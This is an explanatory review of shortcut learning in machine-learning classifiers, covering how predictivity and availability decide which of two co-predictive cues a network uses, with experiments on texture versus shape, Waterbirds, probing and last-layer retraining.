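# Which cue a classifier learns when two cues predict the same label

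## When two cues predict the same label

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into healthy or diseased. Most modern classifiers get their sorting rule from examples. A developer labels each example input with the right category, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The developer never writes the rule down, and often more than one rule matches the examples.

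Suppose a developer wants a classifier that distinguishes computer code from prose, but has only Spanish passages that contain code and English passages that don't. The passages differ in two properties, their language and whether they contain code, which form a grid of four cells.

| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | In training, labelled "code". Both rules answer "code". | Not in training. By content: "prose". By language: "code". |
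| **English** | Not in training. By content: "code". By language: "prose". | In training, labelled "prose". Both rules answer "prose". |

A rule that classifies by content labels every training passage correctly, and so does a rule that classifies by language, answering "code" for any Spanish passage. The two rules give opposite answers on Spanish prose and English code, and nothing in the training set favours either of them. (Two other rules also fit the training set: answering "code" only if the passage is both Spanish and code, and answering "code" if it is either.) When researchers gave a language model further training on this pairing, it classified by language.

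Developers usually check a classifier by holding back a random sample of the collected examples and measuring accuracy on it. That check does not help here, however large the test set is. If a share ε of the collected passages comes from the two missing cells, the language rule gets that share of the test wrong. When ε is zero, both rules score 100%. When ε is 1%, the language rule still scores 99%, and a developer could easily attribute the missing point to noise.

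In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location rather than shape. It could also have solved the training set by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

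Different training runs can also produce different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the models performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on tests designed to probe how they worked.

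Conflict examples, inputs on which the two cues point to different labels, reveal which rule the classifier learned. If the classifier labels Spanish prose "code", it is following language; if it answers "prose", it is following content. This test alone is not quite enough, so experimenters also test English code. A classifier that answers "code" only for Spanish code would look like a content classifier on Spanish prose and like a language classifier on English code.

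Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) generalize this design in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Each cue takes one of L values, and the training set contains only the combinations where all the cues agree, which form the diagonal of the grid. They test the classifier on every cell and score it once per cue, treating that cue as the correct label. A classifier that follows only one cue scores 100% on that cue and 1/L on each of the others. In the code example L is 2, so a classifier that follows only language scores 100% as a language detector and 50% as a code detector, with all the errors in the two conflict cells. No classifier can score 100% on both, because it would have to give two answers to each passage in those cells.

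Researchers can make such a grid from natural data by discarding examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. That left 4,038 reviews for training, with 4,279 counterexamples for testing. Researchers can also add a cue to inputs that normally lack it. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an AI agent was trained on factual questions, which carried a pair of answer tags and called for a web search, and on mathematics questions, which called for running code. When the experimenters attached the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

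### Terms and units

A cue, or feature, is any property of the input that a classifier could use to predict the label. The intended cue, which many papers call the core feature, is the one the developer wants the classifier to use. A shortcut cue, or spurious feature, predicts the label in training but may not predict it in use. In the example, the intended cue is the presence of code and the shortcut cue is Spanish.

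A cue's predictivity and availability may both affect whether a classifier learns it. Predictivity is the fraction of training examples that the cue alone would label correctly. If language alone would give the correct label for 90 of every 100 training passages, its predictivity is 0.9. In the grid above, both cues have a predictivity of 1. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the label. For instance, language may be more available than code because nearly every word of a passage indicates its language, while the code may be a single line.

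Developers also commonly use two methods to turn a language model already trained on a large body of text into a classifier. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A developer might fine-tune a model to reply X to code and Y to prose. Probing leaves the weights unchanged. The developer runs each passage through the model, records its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and trains a simple classifier on them, usually one that takes a weighted sum. A probe for code would output "code" if the weighted sum of thousands of activations was above zero. A probe can use only the information already in the activations, whereas fine-tuning can change the activations themselves.

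Finally, a classifier usually gives a probability for each answer, and experiments on competing cues often report this as log-odds: the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Log-odds are measured here in nats. A value of 0 means the classifier gives both answers equal probability, and the sign shows which answer it rates as more probable. Raising e (about 2.718) to the number of nats gives the odds. Five nats is odds of about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%, and ten nats is about 22,000 to 1, or 99.995%. The two probabilities look nearly the same, but the log-odds show that a classifier at ten nats is far more confident than one at five.

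### Four ways to be the weaker cue

The question of whether a classifier learns the stronger cue is ambiguous, because researchers use "stronger" and "weaker" in several senses, and a cue can be strong in one sense and weak in another.

Which cue a classifier learns depends on more than how predictive each cue is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that neural networks can rely on the less predictive of two cues when it is sufficiently more available.

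One cue may also be harder to extract than the other. The claim that the available cue wins would be circular if "available" only meant "whatever the model ends up using". Hermann and colleagues avoid this by setting availability when they construct the data, before training. They make one cue larger in scale than the other, or apply layers of nonlinear transformation to it so that it is harder to extract, and then see which cue the model uses.

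A cue can also be less noticeable to people, but that tells us little about the model. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught human volunteers and image-recognition networks to sort invented figures, made of coloured patches, into five categories. In one version, overall shape predicted the category in 80% of the training images, while a patch of a particular colour at a particular spot predicted it in all of them. The volunteers kept using shape and overlooked the patch, though it was clearly visible. The networks used such local cues, and used them more as they became more predictive. In one follow-up the researchers removed the shape cue, and in another they told volunteers what kind of local cue to look for. People still failed to learn the task.

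Animals can also learn a cue that the experimenter overlooked. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were in fact using the smell of the paint. It's an anecdote, but it shows why a developer who looks through the training data for shortcuts will mostly find the ones that people notice.

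The remaining sense is lower measured strength. Researchers can compare many pairs of cues and fit one number to each cue, its feature strength, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which cue a classifier follows and by how much. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the fit would predict that the classifier follows language by a margin of 5 nats. Researchers fit the strengths to the results of these comparisons, so when the cue with the lower strength wins, the fit is wrong about that pair. The strengths summarise which cue wins but do not by themselves explain why. They also apply to a particular way of training, so a cue could rank high for probes and low for fine-tuning. An earlier theory used "strength" for a different quantity, which, as Hermann and colleagues point out, mixes predictivity with availability.

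### What makes a cue spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation arises from coincidence or a hidden common cause. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely, and their formal definitions disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, treats an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if it changes the probability of that label in the training data. By that definition, even the presence of code is spuriously correlated with the label "code". In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) also require that the pattern, though predictive in training, be irrelevant to the target function, the rule the classifier is supposed to learn.

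Someone has to specify that rule. Suppose a second developer takes the same Spanish code and English prose and renames the labels "Spanish" and "English" to build a language detector. Language is now the intended cue and content is the shortcut, although the passages haven't changed. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

A review of how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" found that authors mostly don't argue from causes. They judge a correlation by what it does in practice, using four standards: a model should use cues that are relevant to the task, that hold up on new data, that a person would use, or that do no social harm. All four appear in work on competing cues. LaBonte and Muthukumar's definition is about relevance. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, call features spurious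 because their link to the label tends to shift when real-world data shift. Geirhos and colleagues fault classifiers that rely on texture for not recognizing objects as human vision does, and Scimeca and colleagues worry about networks that sort faces by ethnicity.

The standards can conflict. Online abuse mentions some minority groups more often than other text does, so a filter that treats those mentions as a sign of abuse may keep predicting well, but it will also penalize people who innocently name their own group. Human likeness is a doubtful standard in medicine, where the aim may be to do better than a doctor. Even "holds up on new data" is incomplete unless we specify which data. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink conveyed a doctor's opinion, so it would have remained useful as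 long as a doctor always looked first, but it becomes a shortcut once the classifier is supposed to help form that opinion.

That case also differs from the code example in a way that affects the remedy. A classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the training distribution, so ordinary training favors breaking the intended rule. In the code example, following the intended rule doesn't lower the score, but training doesn't favor it either.

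A more recent definition of "spurious" depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) assume that "spurious means surprising", meaning that the fine-tuning data link two things that were independent in the much broader text the model first learned from. This lets one look for spurious links without first listing suspects. But a developer might want to teach the model a new link, and this definition cannot distinguish that from an accident of data collection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues leave the final judgement to someone who knows the domain.

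### Unable to use a cue, or following the other one

A classifier may call English code "prose" because it cannot recognise code, or because it can but learned to classify by language instead. Its output on this conflict example is the same in both cases.

A control experiment trains the same model on data where only the intended cue predicts the label, with code and prose each in both languages, to test whether it can learn that cue. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) run such controls before every comparison in *Learning Which Features Matter* because, they argue, asking which of two features a model prefers makes sense only if it represents both. Some of their language models passed the controls for grammatical features but still classified sentences by superficial features when both predicted the label.

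In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained image networks on plain grey figures that differed only in shape. Some designs could not learn the task, but convolutional networks, a standard design for images, reached nearly 100% accuracy. When colour also predicted the category, an ordinary convolutional network of the same design relied on colour. It then failed to identify the shape category in almost every image where colour and shape indicated different categories. Because this design could learn shape when colour was absent, a lack of ability cannot explain that network's errors.

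Researchers call the second kind of failure misgeneralisation: the model performs well on the training distribution by a rule that gives unintended answers outside it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent, trained by trial and error to collect a coin, that could still get through new levels of its game but no longer went after the coin. The paper classes both this and a classifier's use of unreliable features as forms of "competent misgeneralization". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also excludes cases where the model could not have pursued the intended goal, though it describes its definition of a capability as provisional. Control experiments show that a model can learn the intended cue when no other cue competes with it, but they don't show whether the classifier that relied on language still registers the code at all.

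## Colour against shape, and an easy cue against a reliable one

A probe can show whether a network still carries information about a cue that does not affect its answers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed networks before and after training them on competing cues. Researchers have built on or disputed their results in several later studies.

Each of their images shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They generated the images, so they could control how often any two of these cues occurred together. They first probed two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, with random weights, before any training. Even then, the upper layers carried a good deal of information about the images. In both networks, colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

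They then trained the networks on images in which two cues always agreed. In one set every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so shape and colour predicted the label equally well while texture varied freely. In another set shape and texture agreed and colour varied. One cue always ended up much easier to decode than its rival. Colour beat shape and shape beat texture, which is the order the untrained networks had already shown. (They did not pair colour with texture.)

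Training sometimes made the losing cue harder to recover from the network. When shape lost to colour, probes on two of AlexNet's upper layers recovered shape less accurately than they had from the untrained network. Texture declined in the same way in one layer when it lost to shape. These declines occurred even though each losing cue predicted the label perfectly and would have been enough to solve the task. Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar decline in cues that were unrelated to the label. A plausible reason is that once the network can classify every image correctly by colour, little training error remains to strengthen shape.

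They also kept one cue perfectly predictive and varied how often a second cue agreed with it. Training made the second cue harder to decode, by about as much when the cues agreed half the time as when they were unrelated. Training made the second cue slightly easier to decode only when the cues agreed 90% of the time.

These image results show what a probe can recover, but a classifier may not use all of it. Scimeca and colleagues tested which cues determined the classifiers' answers, using the grid of conflict examples described earlier. On simple figures whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label, three different network designs followed colour almost 100% of the time. Two of them scored 33.3% on every other cue, which is chance for three categories. Without colour, scale became the dominant cue. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then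 gender, then age, but no cue dominated. The three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on held-out faces in which all three agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

### How complex a rule each cue needs

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of the rule each cue requires. Their theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. No procedure can calculate it in general, so they instead measured the fewest parameters (adjustable weights) a network needs to learn a cue's labels with less than 1% training error. They varied the number of parameters by making the layers of one network design narrower or wider.

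| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 (no network they tried succeeded) |

Complexity matters, on their account, because simple rules take up more of the space of possible weights. They borrow a bound from earlier theory. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular rule f is at most about

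2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the rule's complexity and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers the ceiling by the same factor. The bound is only a ceiling, though, and training is not a random draw.

They tested the idea by taking networks that already followed one cue, disturbing their weights, and training them again on the ambiguous images. Networks that followed colour returned to it even after a large disturbance, while those that followed another cue drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. Networks that followed shape resisted this drift better than those that followed scale, although shape needs almost four times as many parameters. So complexity explains well why networks favour colour most and orientation least, but it explains the order of shape and scale less well.

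The parameter counts are also specific to these figures, which use four flat colours on a black background. A cue that is simple in one set of images can be hard in another, which matters for the best-known result about shape and texture.

### Why ImageNet networks seemed to prefer texture

Two years before Hermann and Lampinen's paper, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) reported the opposite order for those two cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with a thousand categories, and made conflict examples by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50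 22.1%.

Hermann and Lampinen found shape ahead of texture in the same designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, so the design alone cannot explain the difference. The training images differ in at least two relevant ways.

One difference is how well each cue predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen made shape and texture equally predictive, but nobody controlled this in ImageNet, where texture predicts the category very well. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a network that can only register patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show an object's outline. It had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% on the new pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape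 in 81% of its decisions on the conflict examples.

The other difference is cropping. Developers usually train ImageNet networks on random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, and a small crop can cut off an animal's outline while leaving plenty of its fur. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced random crops with central ones, and ResNet-50's share of shape decisions rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images, and every shape fitted inside the frame.

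Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also trained networks on large letters built from small copies of another letter, where "shape" and "texture" differ only in size. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This makes it hard to argue that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to testing for texture bias with style transfer, because it spreads the texture, along with colours and bits of outline, over the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's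 parts.

The criticism of the older images is fair, but the comparison between 80% and 28% is less clear than it looks. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Also, removing texture tests whether a network can manage without it, whereas a conflict example tests which cue the network follows when both are present. A network could manage well without texture and still follow it in a conflict.

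### When the easy cue is less reliable

In the experiments so far, the competing cues were either equally predictive by design, or nobody had controlled how predictive they were. In their second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made one cue easier and the other more reliable. They used strings of 32 bits (zeros and ones) instead of images. The first 16 bits carried the easy cue, which a single weighted sum of the bits can extract. The other 16 carried the hard cue, which requires XOR (exclusive or).

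The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 if they are equal. Parity extends this to longer strings: it is 1 if the number of ones is odd. No weighted sum can compute XOR. Suppose there were weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive exactly when the XOR of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Then:

- the input (0, 0) requires b ≤ 0;
- the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0;
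- the input (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero, and this contradicts the last condition. If all four inputs are equally common, neither bit alone helps predict the XOR, because it is 1 half the time whatever the value of that bit. A network has to combine the bits in an intermediate layer before it can use the cue.

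Hermann and Lampinen fixed the hard cue's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy cue's from 0.5 (chance) to 1. They trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples. To measure the network's reliance on one cue, they tested it on new strings in which the other cue no longer predicted the label, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the first cue.

When the easy cue was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that it could learn XOR. As the easy cue became more predictive, the network shifted towards it, and came to rely on it more while it was still the less predictive of the two, for example with the easy cue at 0.8 and the hard cue at 0.9.

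Relying on the easy cue lowers accuracy on new data. If the two cues make their errors independently, the hard cue provides ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats of evidence, and the easy cue ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. When they disagree, the hard cue is right 69% of the time, so the best policy is always to follow it, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the easy cue. But the network had far more weights than training examples, so it could probably have reached low training error without the reliable cue, by fitting the exceptions to the easy cue one by one.

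The experiment used only five runs per setting and one value for the hard cue's predictivity, so it is weak evidence for exactly where the switch happens.

The probe results for the losing cue differed from those in the image experiment. Probes could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless, but they could decode the hard cue only when the reliance test showed that the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better. A probe could still recover a single bit from the hard cue's half of the string with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the bits needed for the XOR but had not combined them. In the image experiment, by contrast, shape was already decodable from an untrained network with random weights, and training made it less decodable.

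### Erased or merely unused

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network usually still represents the cue it does not rely on. A typical network computes features from the input, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut cue no longer predicted the label.

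Their best-known test case, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut cue where it does worst.

| Data set | Intended cue | Shortcut cue | Ordinary training | New last layer |
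|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so these gains show that the networks already encoded information about the intended cue. Even a network trained on birds whose backgrounds always matched scored 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey, compared with 38.4% on its worst group. However, all of these networks had first learned from large general collections of images or text, so they may have had good features for birds before the background became a shortcut.

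To rule that out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on pairs of pictures, one above the other. The upper picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the easy shortcut. When both pictures indicated the same label in every training example, the network relied entirely on the digit and so scored 0% on its worst group. A probe could still identify the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the pictures indicated different labels in 1% of training examples, the probe identified the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

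This fits Hermann and Lampinen's results better than it first seems to. In their image experiments, the losing cue predicted the label as perfectly as the winning one, and the networks had no earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found the greatest losses under these conditions.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage lies in the features and how much in the last layer. They trained one network on clean images, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and another on skewed images, where nearly all examples carried it. The skewed network makes more errors on clean test images. They then asked what would happen if the last layer had learned from clean images while the features below it came from the skewed network. With "er" for the error rate on clean images, the extra errors split into two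 parts:

er(skewed) − er(clean) = [er(skewed) − er(mixed)] + [er(mixed) − er(clean)].

The first bracket is the damage that a clean last layer repairs. The second is the damage that remains because of the features, and they call this core feature forgetting.

On the bird images, with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the clean network had an error rate of 2.1% and the skewed one 18.2%. A clean last layer would remove 67% of that gap, or about 11 percentage points, leaving about 5 due to the features. Across three data sets and four network designs, the share that the last layer could remove ranged from 67% to 88%. For the same ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the share was similar but the gap was much larger, from 7.1% to 36.7%, leaving about 10 points due to the features. This suggests that the losing cue is mostly present in the features but unused by the last layer, and partly missing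 from the features. "Forgetting" may be the wrong word for the missing part, because the measure compares two networks rather than two moments in training, and so cannot distinguish information that training destroyed from information that the network never built.

The extra errors require both features that carry the shortcut and a last layer that gives it weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov also made the opposite swap, putting a last layer trained on skewed images on top of clean features. In most cases nearly all the extra errors disappeared, because clean features carry little of the shortcut. Most of the encoding of the shortcut happened in the early and middle layers, and most of the forgetting happened in the later ones.

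A network can also use a cue that leaves only a faint trace in its activations. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard cue, its activations closely resembled those of a network that used only the easy one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes the same imbalance in networks that had fully learned all their features. The order of learning accounts for part of this imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching a network the hard feature first narrows the gap.

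Retraining the last layer also has limits in recovering the intended cue. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised the share of shape decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with the 81.4% they report for a network trained entirely on repainted pictures. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found one possible reason using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Maps of the network's activations showed that some units responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.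 The retrained layer still used some of these units, and changing a unit's weight cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

Retraining the last layer also requires the right examples. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that it brought no improvement when the held-out examples had the same mix of groups as the training set. The gains came mainly from better group balance, with a larger share of examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A developer who has only Spanish code and English prose has no such examples, so retraining the last layer on that data would not help settle whether the classifier the developer gets relies on language or on code.

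## How ease of extraction trades against reliability

Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment had only two levels of difficulty: a cue that a weighted sum can extract and one that needs an intermediate layer. Measuring how much extra availability makes up for a given loss of predictivity requires adjusting the two separately and by degrees. Hermann and colleagues built data sets that allow this, and devised a measure of how far a network's use of a shortcut departs from the best possible use.

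### Setting the two quantities separately

Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the intended cue. Each number comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, centred on yμ_s for the shortcut and yμ_c for the intended cue. The best guess from one cue alone is its sign, so a cue's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

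ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2)), or equivalently μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1).

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04. Within each class, the two numbers have covariance σ, which is 0.6 in the main experiments.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. For each cue, the researchers choose a random direction w of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space, then add the two contributions:

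x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

Raising a cue's amplification, α, is one of the paper's two ways to make the cue more available. A higher α can represent a cue with a wide range of values, or one that recurs throughout the input, as a passage's language does. Only the ratio of the two cues' amplifications, α_s/α_c, matters.

The other way is to vary a cue's "nesting", the number of random layers its contribution passes through. Each layer mixes the values and then squashes them with the function tanh. The information survives, but a network has to undo the layers to recover it, so a cue with fewer layers is more available. Neither method changes how well the cue predicts the label.

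### How much reliance is too much

A classifier that ignored the shortcut entirely would be making a mistake too. The shortcut carries some evidence about the label, and when z_c is close to zero that evidence can settle the answer. For these data the best possible classifier is a weighted sum, which the standard method of linear discriminant analysis finds. Its weights on z_s and z_c are in the proportion

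(μ_s − σμ_c) : (μ_c − σμ_s).

If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the intended cue has a predictivity of 0.9, and their covariance is 0.6, the optimal classifier weights them in the ratio 0.27 to 0.66, giving the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the intended cue. Adding the shortcut raises accuracy only from 90% to about 90.7%, because the covariance means the two cues tend to be wrong on the same examples.

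Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a difference:

bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

To measure reliance, they record the classifier's answers on an evenly spaced 30 × 30 grid of values of z_s and z_c, which includes many conflict examples. Write P(+ | z_s > 0) for the share of grid points with positive z_s that the classifier labels +1. Their formula then amounts to

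reliance = |P(+ | z_s > 0) − P(+ | z_s < 0)| − |P(+ | z_c > 0) − P(+ | z_c < 0)|.

A classifier scores 1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the intended cue, and 0 if it uses both equally. The optimal classifier in the example above scores about −0.67.

A positive bias means that a network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the intended cue. One illustrated network has a bias of 0.53. At the predictivities just given, its reliance would be about −0.14, so it would use the two cues almost equally, whereas the optimal classifier mostly uses the intended cue. When the cues are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0, so a positive bias does mean that the network uses the shortcut more than the intended cue.

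Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measure shortcut bias without comparing the model to an optimal classifier. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one cue and agree in the other, and compare how often the model gives both inputs the same answer with how often the inputs have the same label. This works when the intended cue is always right, because any departure from it is an error. In the Gaussian data neither cue is always right, so the model has to be compared with a classifier that makes the best use of both.

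### What increased the bias

The default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples and averaged ten runs per setting. With both predictivities at 0.9, the networks preferred the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they could prefer the shortcut even when it was the less predictive cue, so availability can override predictivity. The pattern also held at covariances of 0.4 and 0.8.

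They then fixed the amplification ratio at 64, with predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the intended cue, and varied the size of the network. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data.

Nonlinear units also increased the bias. In networks with two hidden layers, an amplification ratio of 32 and equally predictive cues, ReLU and tanh units both produced more bias than linear units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had relatively little. A linear network can cancel the amplification exactly by giving the intended cue a proportionally larger weight, so a difference in scale does not make the best linear rule any worse.

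Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. In the nesting experiment, both cues had the same amplification, the shortcut had no extra layers, and the number of extra layers on the intended cue varied. Networks preferred the cue with fewer layers, though this result comes from only three runs per setting.

In a test of the idea on images, each picture contained a circle and a square, each coloured according to the value of one cue. The circle carried the shortcut cue, and enlarging it amplified that cue. When both cues were equally predictive, at 0.9, a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 discussed earlier, became more biased towards the circle as it grew from one to five times its base size. With the circle four times as large, the network was biased towards it even when its colour predicted the label less well than the square's. An image background usually covers more pixels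 than the object in front of it, so size alone could explain part of why networks classify by background.

### Birds, backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues next trained ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs from the Waterbirds collection. They made the bird match the label 99% of the time and varied how often the background did. If the two cues err independently, the bird provides ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, of evidence, and a background that matches the label 95% of the time provides about 2.9 nats. The best policy is therefore to follow the bird when the two cues conflict.

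As the background became more predictive, the networks' reliance on it grew more than the optimal classifier's did. Their accuracy rose steeply on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell steeply where they conflicted, while the optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. The same thing happened with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, when the networks had to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" and the other cue was whether the person was smiling.

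The researchers infer from this excess that background is more available than bird, and smiling more available than attractiveness. On its own, this inference is close to the circular use of "available" that they avoid in their synthetic data. They also compare the networks with a classifier that is given the kind of bird in each picture, whereas the networks had to learn to identify it from 1,200 training images, without earlier training. Some of the excess may come from networks that could not identify the birds reliably, for which the background would have been the better cue.

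Their next experiment addresses the first objection because they varied the availability of the background themselves. They enlarged the bird, or they removed parts of the background, greyed it, blurred it, or added noise to it, with at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. In general, the less usable the background became, the more often the networks identified the bird correctly in conflict pictures. Enlarging the bird covers more of the background but also makes the bird easier to recognise, so it is a less clean test than the other changes, which alter only the background.

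Similar effects appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when the researchers trained only its last layer. Pretraining helped, but the network's predictions still depended on how usable the background was.

### Transformers and larger training sets

The networks in the Gaussian experiments learned from only 3,200 examples, and Hermann and colleagues did not test transformers, the design behind current language models. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses the same two quantities, predictivity and availability, to compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks of the Gaussian experiments. Each cue is the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a string. Random label errors determine how predictive the cue is, and a longer string makes it less available.

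Transformers handled low predictivity better than MLPs did, but low availability worse. Factors other than design may partly explain this, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training set).

In one experiment, Paren set an 8-bit cue with a predictivity of 0.85 against a second cue of varying length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both designs learned to use the better cue in every case. So, at least when a network can learn the harder cue, it may rely on an easier but less reliable one partly because it has had too few training examples.

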